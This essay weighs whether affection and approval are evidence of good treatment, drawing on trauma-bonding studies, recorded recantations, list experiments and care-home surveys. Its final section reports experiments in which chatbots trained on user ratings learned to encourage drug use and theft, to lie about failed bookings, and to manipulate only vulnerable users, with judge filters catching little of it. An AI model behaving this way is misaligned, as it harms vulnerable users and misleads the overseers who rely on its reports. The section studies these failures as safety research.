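Later quantitative work has mostly examined people's general attachment style rather than their bond with a particular abuser. *Exploring Relationships* (Velotti, Beomonte Zobel and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 113 studies of attachment style and partner violence, 47 of which looked at victims. In the studies that did not separate different kinds of violence, people with anxious attachment were usually somewhat more likely to be victims, but the positive correlations ran only from 0.13 to 0.30. In one study, insecure attachment no longer predicted victimisation once the researchers controlled for participants' wish to make a good impression. These findings do not test traumatic bonding, but they do count against the idea that victims are a distinct type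 of person.

Gilbert Reyes, in the encyclopedia entry *Traumatic Bonding*, finds some support for the theory, particularly for the claim that intermittent abuse predicts distress after a relationship ends. But he thinks nobody has studied the most puzzling part, the longing for an abuser after separation, rigorously enough to settle the matter.

### Women who could afford to leave

Many women stay with abusers because of money, children or fear, which makes it hard to tell what affection contributes. In *The Invisible Abuser*, Lesiak and Gelsthorpe (2025) tried to exclude these other reasons by recruiting 18 British women who had been financially independent and who said they had stayed with abusive partners only because of their feelings. They found the women, aged 26 to 60, through social media and a domestic violence charity in Nottingham. The group included a dentist, a general practitioner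 and a programmer, and many had lived apart from their partners. All the relationships had ended, usually because the man had left, and most of the women badly wanted their partners back.

Each woman talked for two to three hours over Zoom. Lesiak and Gelsthorpe grouped what they heard into three themes.

They called the first "My two-faced 'soulmate'". Every woman described a man who could be charming and loving and also cruel. One woman, Amelia, could not recall a single moment that stood out as really happy from her earlier twelve-year marriage to a man who did not abuse her. She said she could list a hundred from the abusive relationship. If a survey had asked her to rate each man by her happiest times with him, she would have rated the abuser much higher.

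The second theme was childhood trauma. All 18 women described painful childhoods and said their partners had had them too, which made the couple feel close. The men later used this shared history against the women. Inga's partner brought up her childhood in front of friends, and she came to think he did it to distance her from them. Amelia's mother had been murdered, but her partner would still insist that his childhood had been harder than hers.

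Under the third heading, "You're my drug", the women compared their feelings to addiction. They knew the relationship was bad for them but still felt pulled back. Three moved to other cities to avoid contact. Emma let her parents believe she had left for a wonderful job, when she had been looking for work far away from him. Another woman, who chose the name Moon, could not sleep for months after the break-up and said that being without him was worse than the abuse, though the pain stopped after a few months.

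Lesiak and Gelsthorpe conclude that abusers deliberately create attachment in their victims, a tactic they call *attachment weaponisation*. Lesiak describes the bond more strongly in the University of Cambridge's *Study shows how domestic abusers build 'trauma bonds' with victims* (2025), as the result of "deliberate brainwashing". She says the women's stories were so alike that they might all have been talking about the same man.

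The interviews cannot establish that much. Nobody interviewed the men, so their intentions are inferred from what their former partners remembered. Some may well have planned it, but a man who loses his temper and is then truly sorry would put his partner through much the same cycle. The similarity of the stories is also less striking because Lesiak and Gelsthorpe only accepted women who had stayed out of love. They did not speak to women whose partners had behaved the same way but who had formed no bond or had left at once. Without them, nobody can say whether alternating affection and cruelty caused the bond, or whether a painful childhood made it more likely.

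If even one of the women had no money worries, no shared home and no threats to fear, then people can become attached to an abuser without those pressures. But this depends on the women's answers being accurate. Lesiak and Gelsthorpe relied on a single screening question, and the advertisement had already told applicants which answer would qualify them.

Whether the men acted on purpose matters a good deal for blame and perhaps for the law, but not for the value of affection as evidence. Amelia's happy memories are an equally poor guide to how her partner treated her whether or not he planned the happy times.

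### Stockholm syndrome and its rivals

The best-known story of affection for an abuser comes from a 1973 bank robbery in Stockholm. The robbers took four hostages, who defended their captors after being released and would not testify against them. Journalists began calling this response *Stockholm syndrome*, and some researchers now use the term interchangeably with trauma bonding.

Stockholm syndrome seems to be uncommon. Lesiak and Gelsthorpe cite an estimate from the late 1990s, based on more than 1,200 hostage and barricade incidents in an FBI database, that about 8 per cent of victims showed any feature of it. They know of no later update. Even if the estimate is rough, it suggests that captivity and unequal power are not enough to produce affection, because nearly all hostages face both.

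Researchers have defined the other conditions for attachment rather loosely. *Does the Stockholm Syndrome affect female sex workers?* lists preconditions that include a believable threat to the victim's survival and some kindness from the captor. But the paper counts anything that helps the victim survive as kindness, including the food and shelter that a brothel owner has to provide to keep women working. Almost every captive who survives to be interviewed would have received kindness in this sense, so it cannot explain why only some become attached.

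*A Case of Post-traumatic Stress Disorder (PTSD) Complicated by Stockholm Syndrome* describes a woman whose ex-husband had stabbed her and nearly killed her. She developed empathy and attachment towards him only as her trauma symptoms began to improve. This timing matches the last step of Dutton and Painter's theory, in which longing becomes prominent as fear fades. However, one patient cannot show how common this is.

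Lesiak and Gelsthorpe object to three older explanations because each blames the victim: that women enjoy the abuse (masochism), that they have learned to be helpless, and that they encourage the man's behaviour for their own gratification (codependency). They compare this to investigating road accidents on the assumption that the pedestrian is always responsible. There is also evidence against learned helplessness. Henderson cites a 1987 study in which women who had given up hope of the relationship changing were more likely to leave it, whereas the theory implies that resignation would keep them there.

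Lesiak and Gelsthorpe complain that learned helplessness came from experiments on dogs. This objection is odd, because they rely on animal experiments for their own claims about intermittent reinforcement.

The psychologists Doychak and Raghavan prefer the term *trauma-coerced attachment*, which they developed in work on victims of sex trafficking. They want to align it with the criteria in the DSM, the American psychiatric manual, partly to help victims who face criminal charges. The new term treats victims more fairly, but it presents coercion as the cause of the attachment, which the studies above have not established.

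Bailey and colleagues (2023), in *Appeasement*, make the more radical proposal that much of the affection was never there. They argue that little research supports the supposed bond between kidnap victims and their captors, and they want to replace "Stockholm syndrome" with *appeasement*, a survival strategy in which a victim tries to calm a dangerous person by seeming emotionally connected to him. The Royal College of Psychiatrists, in *Women held for 30 years in slavery*, describes an earlier version of the idea by the psychiatrists Chris Cantor and John Price, who thought the reaction had evolved. A letter in the journal that published *Appeasement*, *History of the term 'appeasement'* (2023), disputes the history that Bailey and colleagues gave.

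Some abduction survivors resent the term "Stockholm syndrome" because it implies that they must have loved their abductor. A proponent of the newer appeasement account describes three such survivors in an interview published by NICABM, an American organisation that trains therapists.

Two women in *Understanding Resistance Among Survivors of Domestic Violence and Abuse*, a British study with survivors, described appeasing their abusers in ordinary ways that would have looked like contentment to a visitor. One kept wearing a top that her partner liked, although she hated it. The other had learned that silence calmed her partner's anger, so she kept quiet while she gradually planned her escape.

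Bonding changes a victim's feelings, while appeasement hides them, so a safe, private interview could reveal appeasement but would not correct for a bond. Appeasement explains praise during captivity well, and may also explain some withdrawn accusations. It explains less well why some Stockholm hostages defended the robbers after the siege, or why some women tell a researcher months after a separation that they want their abuser back. Bonding and appeasement probably both occur, sometimes in the same person.

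### Rat pups that approach pain

In animal experiments, researchers can create an attachment and vary the treatment, which lets them compare a mix of kindness and punishment with steady kindness. The human studies lack this comparison. Some of the older animal work supports the theory. Henderson describes a 1955 experiment in which dogs that people sometimes indulged and sometimes punished became more oriented towards humans than dogs that people always indulged.

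Most of the recent work is on newborn rats, which are blind and deaf and find their mother by smell. In a typical experiment, researchers let a pup smell peppermint, give it a mild electric shock, and later test whether it approaches or avoids the smell. Rincón-Cortés and Sullivan (2014), in *Early Life Trauma and Attachment*, report that pups up to about nine days old approach it, even though they feel the shock and cry out. The smell takes on the role of the mother's own odour and even helps pups attach to a nipple. From about the tenth day, the same training teaches pups to avoid the smell, but if their mother is present, they still learn to prefer it.

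The stress hormone corticosterone appears to control when pups switch from learning to prefer a smell paired with a shock to learning to avoid it. In very young pups, a shock barely raises corticosterone, and the amygdala, a brain region central to learning fear, is not involved in the learning. These pups learn to avoid the smell if researchers give them extra corticosterone before training. Twelve-day-old pups go back to learning a preference if researchers remove their adrenal glands, which produce the hormone.

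The mother's presence works in the same way, by keeping her pups' corticosterone low. *Preverbal trauma as a history-dependent response architecture* (Hancock and Becht-Buss, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers restored the hormone, and the pups learned avoidance even with their mother present.

Bisaz and Sullivan (2012), in *Developmental Neurobiology of the Rat Attachment System and Its Modulation by Stress*, suggest why evolution might favour such a system. Rat mothers handle their pups roughly and sometimes trample them as they enter or leave the nest. A pup that learned to avoid its mother when she hurt it would soon go without milk and warmth. Very young pups therefore learn to approach a smell whether it comes with stroking, milk or pain.

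*A comparative evaluation of the role of olfaction in attachment* reports that pups approach a smell paired with shock just as they approach one paired with stroking. An observer who saw a pup hurry towards peppermint could not tell whether it had been shocked or stroked, so the likelihood ratio would be about 1, and the approach would be almost no evidence of how the pup had been treated. This has limits, since prolonged maltreatment can disrupt a pup's attachment to its mother.

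One result seems to contradict the idea that unpredictable cruelty strengthens attachment. In *Sexually dimorphic effects of early life stress in rat pups*, Mohammadi, Prusator and colleagues (2016) mainly studied later bladder problems, but they first exposed 79 pups to the smell of peppermint for 30 seconds at a time, eleven times a day for five days. One group received a "predictable" shock in the last second of each exposure, a second group received an "unpredictable" shock two minutes afterwards, and a third received no shock. In a maze that offered peppermint or clean bedding, only the pups given predictable shocks preferred peppermint.

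The word "unpredictable" is misleading, because the second group's shock always came two minutes after the smell. That delay was too long for the pups to connect the two. The experiment therefore shows that pups form the preference only when they experience the smell and the pain together. It does not test what happens when pain comes at random or alternates with comfort.

The rat pup experiments do not support the idea that attachment to an abuser depends on intermittent treatment. The pups that formed an attachment received a shock with every exposure, so they did not need alternating cruelty and kindness to become attached.

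Very little of this applies to adults. Opendak and Sullivan (2016), in *Unique neurobiology during the sensitive period for attachment*, stress that the infant brain handles trauma through circuits specialised for attachment and is not an immature version of the adult brain. Older rats learn to avoid a smell paired with a shock, which is the opposite of what traumatic bonding would require. Hancock and Becht-Buss likewise call the model's relevance to humans "deliberately narrow", and they mean human infants, not adults.

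The pup studies make it more plausible that a creature can be attached to a carer who treats it badly, especially if it would die without that carer. They provide no evidence that the same thing happens to an adult woman with her own job and flat.

### How often does mistreatment produce affection?

How strongly a declaration of love indicates good treatment depends on how many badly treated partners would also make one. Suppose that 80 per cent of well-treated partners say they are in love (an invented figure). The likelihood ratio would be 10 if only 8 per cent of badly treated partners said so too, but about 1.1 if 70 per cent did.

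None of these studies gives the percentage of badly treated partners who are attached to their abuser. Dutton and Painter recruited women who had already left, and Lesiak and Gelsthorpe excluded anyone who had stayed for reasons other than love. The FBI's estimate of 8 per cent comes closest, because it includes hostage incidents whether or not anyone grew fond of the captor. But hostages and captors usually start as strangers, whereas most abused partners were in love before the abuse began, so the figure for couples is probably much higher.

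If the 1993 results are right, stronger affection could even be a sign of worse treatment. Among those 75 women, the most attached had suffered more abuse than the least attached, so ranking the men by how much their former partners missed them would have tended to put the more abusive ones near the top. Henderson's weaker results are a reason not to rely on this.

The interviews more firmly support a more modest claim, that strong affection can survive serious mistreatment and that people may express it in private, to a stranger, after the relationship has ended. Confidential surveys alone would therefore not remove the problem. Waiting might help more. Moon's craving eventually stopped, and the attachment Dutton and Painter measured fell over six months, though most of it remained.

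Lesiak and Gelsthorpe's participants are also the closest human comparison for someone attached to a chatbot. Most people can cancel a companion app in a few minutes without losing money, so a check for practical obstacles would class nearly all of them as free to leave. It would have classed these 18 women as free to leave too, although they stayed attached because of how they felt when their abuser was gone. A measure of how hard it was for them to leave would have been close to zero if it omitted those feelings.

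## Recorded recantations and disguised surveys

Interviews after a relationship has ended depend on people's memories and what they choose to tell. Some researchers have instead compared a favourable statement with what the same person said earlier, with recordings of the conversations in between, or with answers that people gave in secret. Recordings can help show whether pressure or attachment led someone to defend a person who hurt them. Secret answers can show how many people claim to approve when they don't.

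### Phone calls from a jail

A victim *recants* when she withdraws an accusation. In *Meet me at the hill where we used to park*, Bonomi, Gangamma and colleagues (2011) studied how this happens by listening to prisoners' calls that a jail in Washington State had recorded for security. Prosecutors gave them tapes involving 25 men charged with felony domestic violence. They analysed the 17 couples in which the woman decided to recant, with 30 to 192 minutes of conversation for each. Most of the other tapes were inaudible or incomplete, or the man was talking to someone else. The women's injuries included broken bones, and several had lost consciousness while their partners strangled them.

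The researchers describe five stages, though couples often moved back and forth between them:

1. The couple argue about the attack, and the woman holds to her account. One woman told her partner that he had strangled her until she could not breathe.
2. The man plays down the violence and describes his own suffering. He is depressed, he cannot bear the jail, and he misses her and the children.
3. The couple talk about their love, their memories and what life would be like apart. One woman played their song down the phone, and he cried.
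4. The man asks or tells her to recant, and she agrees.
5. They plan what to say and blame the state for separating them. One man told his partner to say that she had lied to the police out of jealousy. She might get five or ten days in jail for it, he said, but that was better than 60 to 90 days for him.

The women usually changed their minds when the man appealed to their sympathy. One woman refused to help and threatened to tell the police about earlier violence, until her partner hinted at suicide and asked whether anybody loved him. Her tone changed at once, and she spent the remaining calls calming him and promising to help get him out. The men also wore the women down by minimizing the violence, but this alone did not change their minds. In one couple, their child's distress finally changed the woman's mind. Only one man made a direct threat.

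This surprised people who worked with victims. In *Jailhouse phone calls reveal why domestic violence victims recant* (Grabmeier, 2011), Bonomi says the usual explanation for recanting had been fear of more violence.

A court that heard only the woman's final story would be told that the attack had not happened, or had not been serious. On the tapes, she describes the attack in detail and later helps to invent the different version she planned to tell. She seems to have sincerely wanted him home. Her recantation was therefore good evidence that she was attached to him, but very poor evidence of how he had treated her.

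How weak a recantation is as evidence that no abuse occurred depends on how often real victims recant. Bonomi and colleagues cite reports that as many as 80 per cent do, but note that rigorous figures are lacking. If 80 per cent is right, the likelihood ratio would be only 1 ÷ 0.8, or 1.25, even if every woman who had made a false accusation withdrew it. An observer who started with even odds would, after a recantation, put the chance that no abuse had occurred at 56 per cent.

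### Were the men holding back?

Bonomi and colleagues had no tapes of women who stood by their accusations. Those women may have heard the same pleas and refused, in which case appeals to sympathy would be common among jailed men but would not explain why some women recanted. The evidence that sympathy mattered is the order of events within the calls and the researchers' judgement of when a woman's voice softened.

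An automated message also told each couple that the jail was recording them, which gave the men a reason not to make threats. Bonomi doubted that the message had much effect, because the men were desperate to get out. The calls support her to some extent, since the couples openly rehearsed lies that a prosecutor could hear. She thought the men avoided threats because a frightened woman might hang up.

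That explanation suggests a limit on the finding. Sympathy may have been the men's best tool because custody had taken away the others. From jail, a man cannot stop his partner from hanging up or follow her into the next room, as he could at home. He also does not need to state a threat to a woman he has already strangled. Nobody interviewed the women, so it is not known what they privately feared or how much money troubles, which many couples discussed, mattered.

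An appeal for sympathy can also be a threat. Kurbatfinski, Letourneau and colleagues (2025), in *Don’t You Love Me?*, interviewed 29 people in the Canadian province of Alberta who had left abusive partners, 18 from sexual and gender minorities and 11 rural women. They count threats of suicide, faked illness and appeals about the children as tactics of coercive control. A man who says he will kill himself if his partner leaves is asking for pity and also making it harder for her to leave. He can do this without any power to punish her, and a chatbot could make a similar appeal.

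Having friends or relatives with them during a call seemed to help the women resist their partners, although all 17 eventually recanted. This fits the idea that a person's approval is weaker evidence when they are isolated.

### Leaving and staying in the same conversation

*Recantation* concerns what a woman will tell a court. A follow-up study of recorded calls, *Its (Not) Over*, looked at what victims and detained abusers told each other about the future of the relationship. They commonly said it was over, and the victim was more likely to say so first. The abuser responded by challenging her, declaring his love, or asking for sympathy or help. If none of this worked, he agreed with her. These responses caused more conflict, but they also kept the couple talking and helped the relationship recover.

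One of these women might therefore say she wanted to leave if surveyed early in a call, but say she wanted to stay if asked an hour later. A retention figure would not capture the first answer.

For *Experiences of women facing intimate partner violence* (2025), Rodrigues, Vernasque and colleagues interviewed 20 women in the Brazilian state of São Paulo who had come to a police station to revoke protective orders against their partners. The interviews took place in a private room at the station, or at home when the partner was out. The women generally acknowledged the violence, including punches, kicks and strangulation, but still wanted the order lifted. They spoke of love, guilt, children who missed their father, and a belief that the violence would stop.

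These women were not hiding what had happened, so they did not make their requests to conceal it. Some requests came from attachment, but one woman also recalled her partner saying he would kill her if she left, and police staff worried that some requests were coerced. Even a candid interview may not separate the two motives, because a woman can both love and fear a man, and she may be unsure which feeling brought her to the station.

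### Children who take back an accusation

Children depend on their families more completely than most adults depend on a partner. *Recanting Children's Descriptions of Influences and Pressures to Recant* (Szojka, Wylie and colleagues, 2026) examined 53 interviews from Los Angeles County in which children aged 4 to 15 withdrew accusations of sexual abuse by a family member, usually a father or stepfather. Specialist interviewers had questioned the children for the police and social services. The researchers read all of the more than 11,000 pairs of questions and answers and noted anything that might have led the child to recant.

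In 87 per cent of the interviews, the child mentioned at least one such influence. The child spoke warmly of the suspect in 51 per cent, felt guilty in 53 per cent, and talked about separation from their family in 55 per cent. One 12-year-old wanted to send her father cards and photographs, and worried that other people would hurt him in jail. Pressure from the family came up in 38 per cent of interviews, most often from a mother who did not support the accusation. Only 4 per cent mentioned pressure from the suspect. One girl had borrowed a friend's phone to call her grandfather, who sounded happy to hear her voice and told her to tell her school that it was a lie.

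Taken at face value, these figures are consistent with the evidence from the jail calls that affection matters more than threats, but children may under-report pressure. Szojka and colleagues point out that the most effective pressure would also lead a child to deny having felt any. They describe an 11-year-old who testified that nobody had pressured her, despite extensive evidence that her mother and aunt had questioned her sceptically and made suggestions.

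Another finding suggests that pressure matters more than the children's own accounts imply. An earlier study that Szojka and colleagues cite found that children whom social workers had moved out of the home recanted less often. We would expect the reverse if missing their families were the main reason for recanting. The difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for how supportive the mother was, which suggests that removal helps when it takes a child away from an unsupportive parent.

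The new study has no comparison group of children who kept to their accusations, and those children may have loved the suspect just as much. Some of the original accusations may also have been false, although social services had substantiated about nine in ten. Research with outside evidence of abuse gives mixed results. A study summarised in a bibliography from the NCAC, an American child-advocacy organisation, found that children were more likely to recant when the abuse was corroborated and when it was more severe. Another, cited by Szojka and colleagues, found somewhat less recantation in corroborated cases, though the difference could have been due to chance.

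### Hiding an answer inside a count

Recordings like these are rare, and nobody can listen to everyone who answers an opinion poll. The *list experiment* is an easier way to detect preference falsification, which lets people answer a risky question without revealing their own answer.

Suppose a company wants to know how many of its 200 employees trust their manager. It randomly splits them into two groups. The first group sees three harmless statements: "I cycle to work", "I drink coffee" and "I have worked here for over five years". The second group sees the same three plus "I trust my manager". Each employee reports only how many statements are true, not which ones.

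If the first group averages 1.5 and the second averages 1.9, the extra statement added 0.4 per person, so about 40 per cent of employees trust the manager. If 70 per cent had said so when asked directly, the 30-point gap would suggest that many were hiding their views.

An employee who answers "two" has revealed nothing about the manager, but an answer of "four" does reveal something. The method also gives only a figure for the whole group, which is much less precise than one from a direct question. Most importantly, it assumes that people count four statements as accurately as three.

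### Is Putin really popular?

The Levada Center, a Russian polling organisation, found that 85 to 87 per cent of Russians approved of Vladimir Putin in 2024, according to the news outlet iStories (2024), but people in a repressive state may not tell a pollster the truth. Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2017), in *Is Putin's popularity real?*, ran list experiments with about 1,600 people at a time in early 2015. They estimated his support at roughly 80 per cent, within ten points of the figure from direct questions, and concluded that most of it was sincere.

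In the January survey, people who saw a list of three other party leaders supported 1.11 of them on average. People who saw the same list with Putin added supported 1.92. The difference, 0.81, implies that 81 per cent supported Putin, compared with 86 per cent when asked directly. Allowing for its margin of error, the list estimate ranged from 70 to 91 per cent, so the five-point gap could easily have been due to chance.

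When the team repeated the exercise from 2020 to 2022, the gap was much wider. In *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?*, Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2023) did not conclude that Putin's support was largely fake, because their placebo experiments also produced lower estimates for politicians whom Russians had little reason to lie about. These included the Cuban leader Fidel Castro, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev and Pavel Grudinin, a Communist presidential candidate.

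| Survey | Politician | Direct question | List experiment | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | Putin | 86% | 81% | 5 points |
| 2015 | Castro | 60% | 51% | 9 points |
| March 2021 | Putin | 63% | 40–44% | 19–23 points |
| March 2021 | Castro | 56% | 34% | 22 points |
| June 2021 | Putin | 69% | 46–48% | 21–23 points |
| June 2021 | Brezhnev | 61% | 39% | 22 points |
| June 2021 | Grudinin | 30% | 18% | 12 points |
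| June 2022 | Putin | 84% | 63% | 21 points |
| June 2022 | Castro | 54% | 40% | 14 points |

The likely cause is *artificial deflation*, a tendency to undercount that grows with the length of the list. If people forget or skip an item more often when the list has four items, the method will make any fourth item look less popular than it is. Replacing the other politicians with statements about everyday life did not solve the problem. In June 2022, that version lowered Putin's figure by 29 points and Castro's by 31.

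Without the placebos, a researcher could have reported that a fifth of Russians were pretending to support Putin. That reading assumes that Russians were about as nervous about admitting indifference to Brezhnev, who died in 1982, as to Putin. A researcher who defended it would also have to explain the results for Alexei Navalny, the opposition leader the authorities arrested in January 2021. Admitting support for him was plausibly dangerous, yet in March 2021 his measured support was 22 per cent with the direct question and 23 per cent with the list.

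Navalny's result is also a problem for the other reading, because if deflation lowered his figure as it did the others, his real support was well above what people admitted. Frye and colleagues mention another possibility, that careless answers pull every estimate towards 50 per cent. This could help explain why Navalny's figure held up, but not why Brezhnev's fell from 61 to 39, or why Grudinin's fell at all. The researchers think Putin was most plausibly about as popular as the polls suggested, but they don't rule out some concealment. Other teams' list experiments have generally found more concealment when the question is about voting for him.

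Even a perfect list experiment would show only whether people meant what they told the pollster, not why they felt that way. In four Russian surveys, *Endogenous Popularity* (2024) found that changing people's beliefs about Putin's popularity significantly affected their own support for him. Kuran's model predicts that what people declare will shift this way, but their real opinions may shift too, and a list experiment would then count the new opinions as sincere.

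A list experiment on a companion app would have the same limit, since users who praise the app because they cannot bear to lose it would still praise it when their individual answers were hidden.

### Rating the people who wash and dress you

Care-home residents may be both dependent and afraid. They rely on staff for food, washing and help with the toilet, and many cannot easily move elsewhere. *The Connecticut Long Term Care Ombudsman Program* (Reed, Robison and Smith, 2009) reports a survey of 150 residents in 57 homes and assisted-living residences. Among nursing-home residents, 23 per cent told interviewers they worried about retaliation if they complained. Across all types of residence, the figure was 26 per cent among people who had lived there for more than two years and 13 per cent among those who had arrived within the past year.

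Fear was common but far from universal, since 71 per cent of residents said they did not worry. The true share of fearful residents could be higher, because staff helped recruit some of the participants and a frightened resident might deny being frightened. The survey also missed people who were too ill to express themselves. On the other hand, it recruited partly through an annual forum where residents voice concerns to officials, and that forum may have attracted people with complaints.

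Reed and colleagues asked about fear, but not whether it changes satisfaction scores. Simmons and Ouslander (2005), in *Resident and Family Satisfaction With Incontinence and Mobility Care*, came closer to measuring how far those scores can be trusted. In a randomised trial with incontinent residents of long-term care homes, research staff gave one group frequent extra help with walking and using the toilet for eight weeks, which significantly improved that group's continence and mobility. The researchers interviewed residents and relatives before and after, using two kinds of question.

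HealthDay's *Questions Key to Rating Nursing Home Care* reports that researchers asked residents direct questions such as "Are you satisfied with how often a staff member helps you walk?" They also asked how often residents received help and how often they wanted it, then subtracted the first number from the second to measure unmet need. Someone who wanted to walk three times a day but received help only once would have an unmet need of two.

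Residents gave high ratings on the direct questions, but only the measure of unmet need reflected the improvement in care. For this kind of care, the direct rating had a likelihood ratio close to 1, because residents were about as likely to approve before the improvement as after it. This before-and-after comparison is stronger evidence than a comparison between good and bad homes, whose residents may differ in many other ways. Relatives' ratings were no more informative, partly because few relatives knew how often anyone helped the resident.

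In an earlier study with similar results, *A Comparison of Methods to Assess Nursing Home Residents' Unmet Needs*, Levy-Storms, Schnelle and Simmons (2002) asked 70 residents about seven areas of daily care in three ways. In most areas, direct satisfaction questions revealed significantly fewer unmet needs than either comparing actual with preferred care or asking an open question about what residents would change.

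Neither study shows why residents approved. If they were afraid of the staff, a list experiment or a reliably anonymous form should bring out their complaints. Some surveys offer less privacy than that. *The association of care satisfaction and COVID-19 contact restrictions* reports a survey of 419 residents in Germany. Of the 390 who said whether anyone had helped them fill in the form, 81 per cent had received help from someone such as a relative or nurse. The average score for nursing care was 24.6 out of 28.

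If residents had instead come to expect very little, privacy would not change their answers, because they would already be answering honestly. Asking how often they receive help avoids part of this problem, since a resident can count her walks without judging anyone. But the number of walks she says she would like can also fall with her expectations. A resident who has given up hope of walking more than once a day would report no unmet need, even if she could walk three times with help.

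## Experiments that train models on user approval

AI developers train their models to raise user satisfaction ratings. If some users approve of bad treatment, this training could teach a chatbot to treat them badly. Researchers have tested this on simulated users, whose weaknesses they can set in advance. Companies have trained chatbots on the reactions of real users, usually without knowing which ones were vulnerable.

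### Four settings with simulated users

The first controlled demonstration came from Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained chatbots on simulated ratings in four settings:

- Therapy talk: a user with a problem such as gambling, drinking or theft confides in a therapy chatbot and hopes to hear that giving in is fine.
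- Booking assistance: a user asks for a flight, hotel, restaurant or event booking. The booking tool always fails, but only the chatbot can see the error.
- Action advice: a user is unsure whether to do something harmful for the first time, such as smoking.
- Political questions: a user asks about a political topic in a way that reveals their own views.

The experiments had no human participants. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, wrote about 128,000 opening situations. The chatbot in training was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training and at first behaved well in almost every case. A second copy of Llama played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10, except in action advice, where the researchers found Llama unrealistic as a user and used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini instead. Each reply's score was the average of the possible ratings, weighted by how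 likely the rater was to give each one. For example, a 60 per cent chance of an 8 and a 40 per cent chance of a 9 would give a score of 8.4.

Each round of training had three steps:

1. The chatbot held 160 conversations in each type of situation, and the simulated users rated them.
2. The researchers counted the ten highest-rated conversations as thumbs-up and the ten lowest as thumbs-down, and discarded the rest.
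3. They adjusted the chatbot to make replies like the first ten more likely and replies like the last ten less likely. Their method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), learns from separate good and bad examples, so it does not need two answers to the same question.

They then repeated the process with the adjusted chatbot until the ratings stopped rising.

When every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, the chatbots learned it within a few rounds of training. One simulated user of the therapy chatbot, a pharmacist with a gambling problem, was considering selling medicine from work to buy lottery tickets. The trained chatbot called the plan clever and advised her to watch the inventory so nobody would notice. The booking assistant told users that failed bookings had succeeded, acted as if it had not tried to book yet, or cast doubt on whether the trip was a good idea. On political questions,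 the chatbot learned to agree with even the most extreme views. Google's Gemma-2 models, including one more than three times the size of Llama, also became much more harmful after the same training.

This is not very surprising, because the ratings favoured bad behaviour throughout. But many real people with a gambling problem would rate a chatbot poorly for encouraging them to gamble. A harder test is whether the behaviour persists when nearly all users rate it poorly.

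### When only 2 per cent are vulnerable

Williams and colleagues split the therapy users into two groups. They asked Claude to give the vulnerable users traits implying that they were "gullible/overdependent on the chatbot therapist" and easily convinced by it. The other users had traits implying that they were independent and could make their own decisions. The chatbot could see these traits in its notes on each user. Only the vulnerable users rated harmful encouragement highly.

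Even when just 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. The researchers could trigger the harmful advice by editing a user's profile. In one example, from a chatbot trained with 10 per cent vulnerable users, a restaurant owner named Pedro had gone three days without methamphetamine and was struggling to stay awake at work. When his profile described him as overly dependent on the therapist's guidance, the chatbot told him to take a small hit. When it described him as open to other ways of managing stress, the chatbot praised him for staying clean and offered to help him find alternatives.

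To see why training can produce this result, suppose that honest treatment earns 70 per cent approval from all users, while manipulation earns 40 per cent from ordinary users and 95 per cent from the 2 per cent who are vulnerable.

| What the chatbot does | Approval from ordinary users (98%) | Approval from vulnerable users (2%) | Average approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats everyone honestly | 70% | 70% | 70% |
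| Manipulates everyone | 40% | 95% | about 41% |
| Manipulates only the vulnerable | 70% | 95% | 70.5% |

Training on user approval can teach a chatbot to manipulate vulnerable users but not others. A developer might not expect this, because a chatbot that manipulated everyone would get very low ratings. It can happen because training adjusts the chatbot one conversation at a time. Manipulation becomes more likely in conversations similar to those where vulnerable users reward it, and less likely in conversations similar to those where ordinary users punish it. If the chatbot can tell the two kinds of conversation apart, it can learn to behave differently in each, even if it starts with no plan to target people.

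A 25-point rise among 2 per cent of users raises the average by only half a point. A company would need about 130,000 ratings of each version to detect a change that small reliably, and the change would look like an improvement. Among the vulnerable users, the likelihood ratio is 70 ÷ 95, or about 0.74, so their approval is evidence of bad treatment.

### How well must the chatbot know its users?

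Targeting vulnerable users raises approval only if the chatbot seldom mistakes an ordinary user for a vulnerable one. With the invented figures, manipulating a user raises expected approval only when the chance that the user is vulnerable exceeds about 55 per cent. If 2 per cent of users are vulnerable, a clue would have to be about 59 times as common among them as among other users to raise the chance to that level. The notes in the therapy experiment were roughly this informative, because the researchers had written different traits for each group.

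Williams and colleagues also tried less obvious clues to which users were vulnerable, with equal numbers of vulnerable and other users. In one version the groups differed only in their favourite colour, and the chatbot learned to manipulate people who liked red. It learned this faster than it had learned to target people described as gullible, perhaps because the description "gullible" had made it more careful.

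In another version, both groups had identical opening messages and profiles, so the chatbot could identify vulnerable users only from their later replies. It behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with vulnerable users and 20 per cent of those with other users. In the invented example, a chatbot with those rates would average 64.5 per cent approval, less than the 70 per cent it could earn by being honest. The 2 per cent result therefore depends on good clues about who is vulnerable, and it might not hold for a chatbot that starts with no information about each user. A companion app that remembers months of personal conversations would have far more clues.

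Paid annotators are harder to target because a chatbot usually knows nothing about the person who will rate its answer. It can still learn tricks that work on annotators in general. Williams and colleagues point to a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead evaluators about factual and coding questions. The evaluators were real people, though the stakes were much lower than in therapy.

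### Attempts to prevent it

One of two remedies that seemed promising was to continue the chatbot's safety training alongside its training on user ratings. Williams and colleagues mixed in examples from two public collections of human judgements about safe and harmful replies. This did little to reduce harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, even when safety examples made up three-quarters of the training data. But it improved the chatbot's scores on standard safety tests, so a developer relying on those tests would have thought the remedy had worked.

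The other remedy was to have an AI judge, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before the chatbot could learn from them. The researchers tried four versions of the judge:

- a general instruction to identify harmful behaviour;
- a written set of principles to apply;
- a harm scale from 1 to 5, with a strict cut-off at 2;
- the general instruction again, but with rejected conversations kept as examples of what not to do.

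Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version worked best in every setting. In therapy talk and political questions, the judge removed most of the seriously harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from borderline ones that the judge let through. After filtering, the booking assistant stopped lying about failed bookings but learned to talk users out of booking, which is harder to recognise as deception. Letting the judge see the failed bookings and telling it that hiding errors from users counted as deception helped very little.

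A filter changes which conversations the chatbot learns from, but the ratings still favour whatever the user likes best among those that remain. If the judge overlooks a subtle form of manipulation, training can still reward it.

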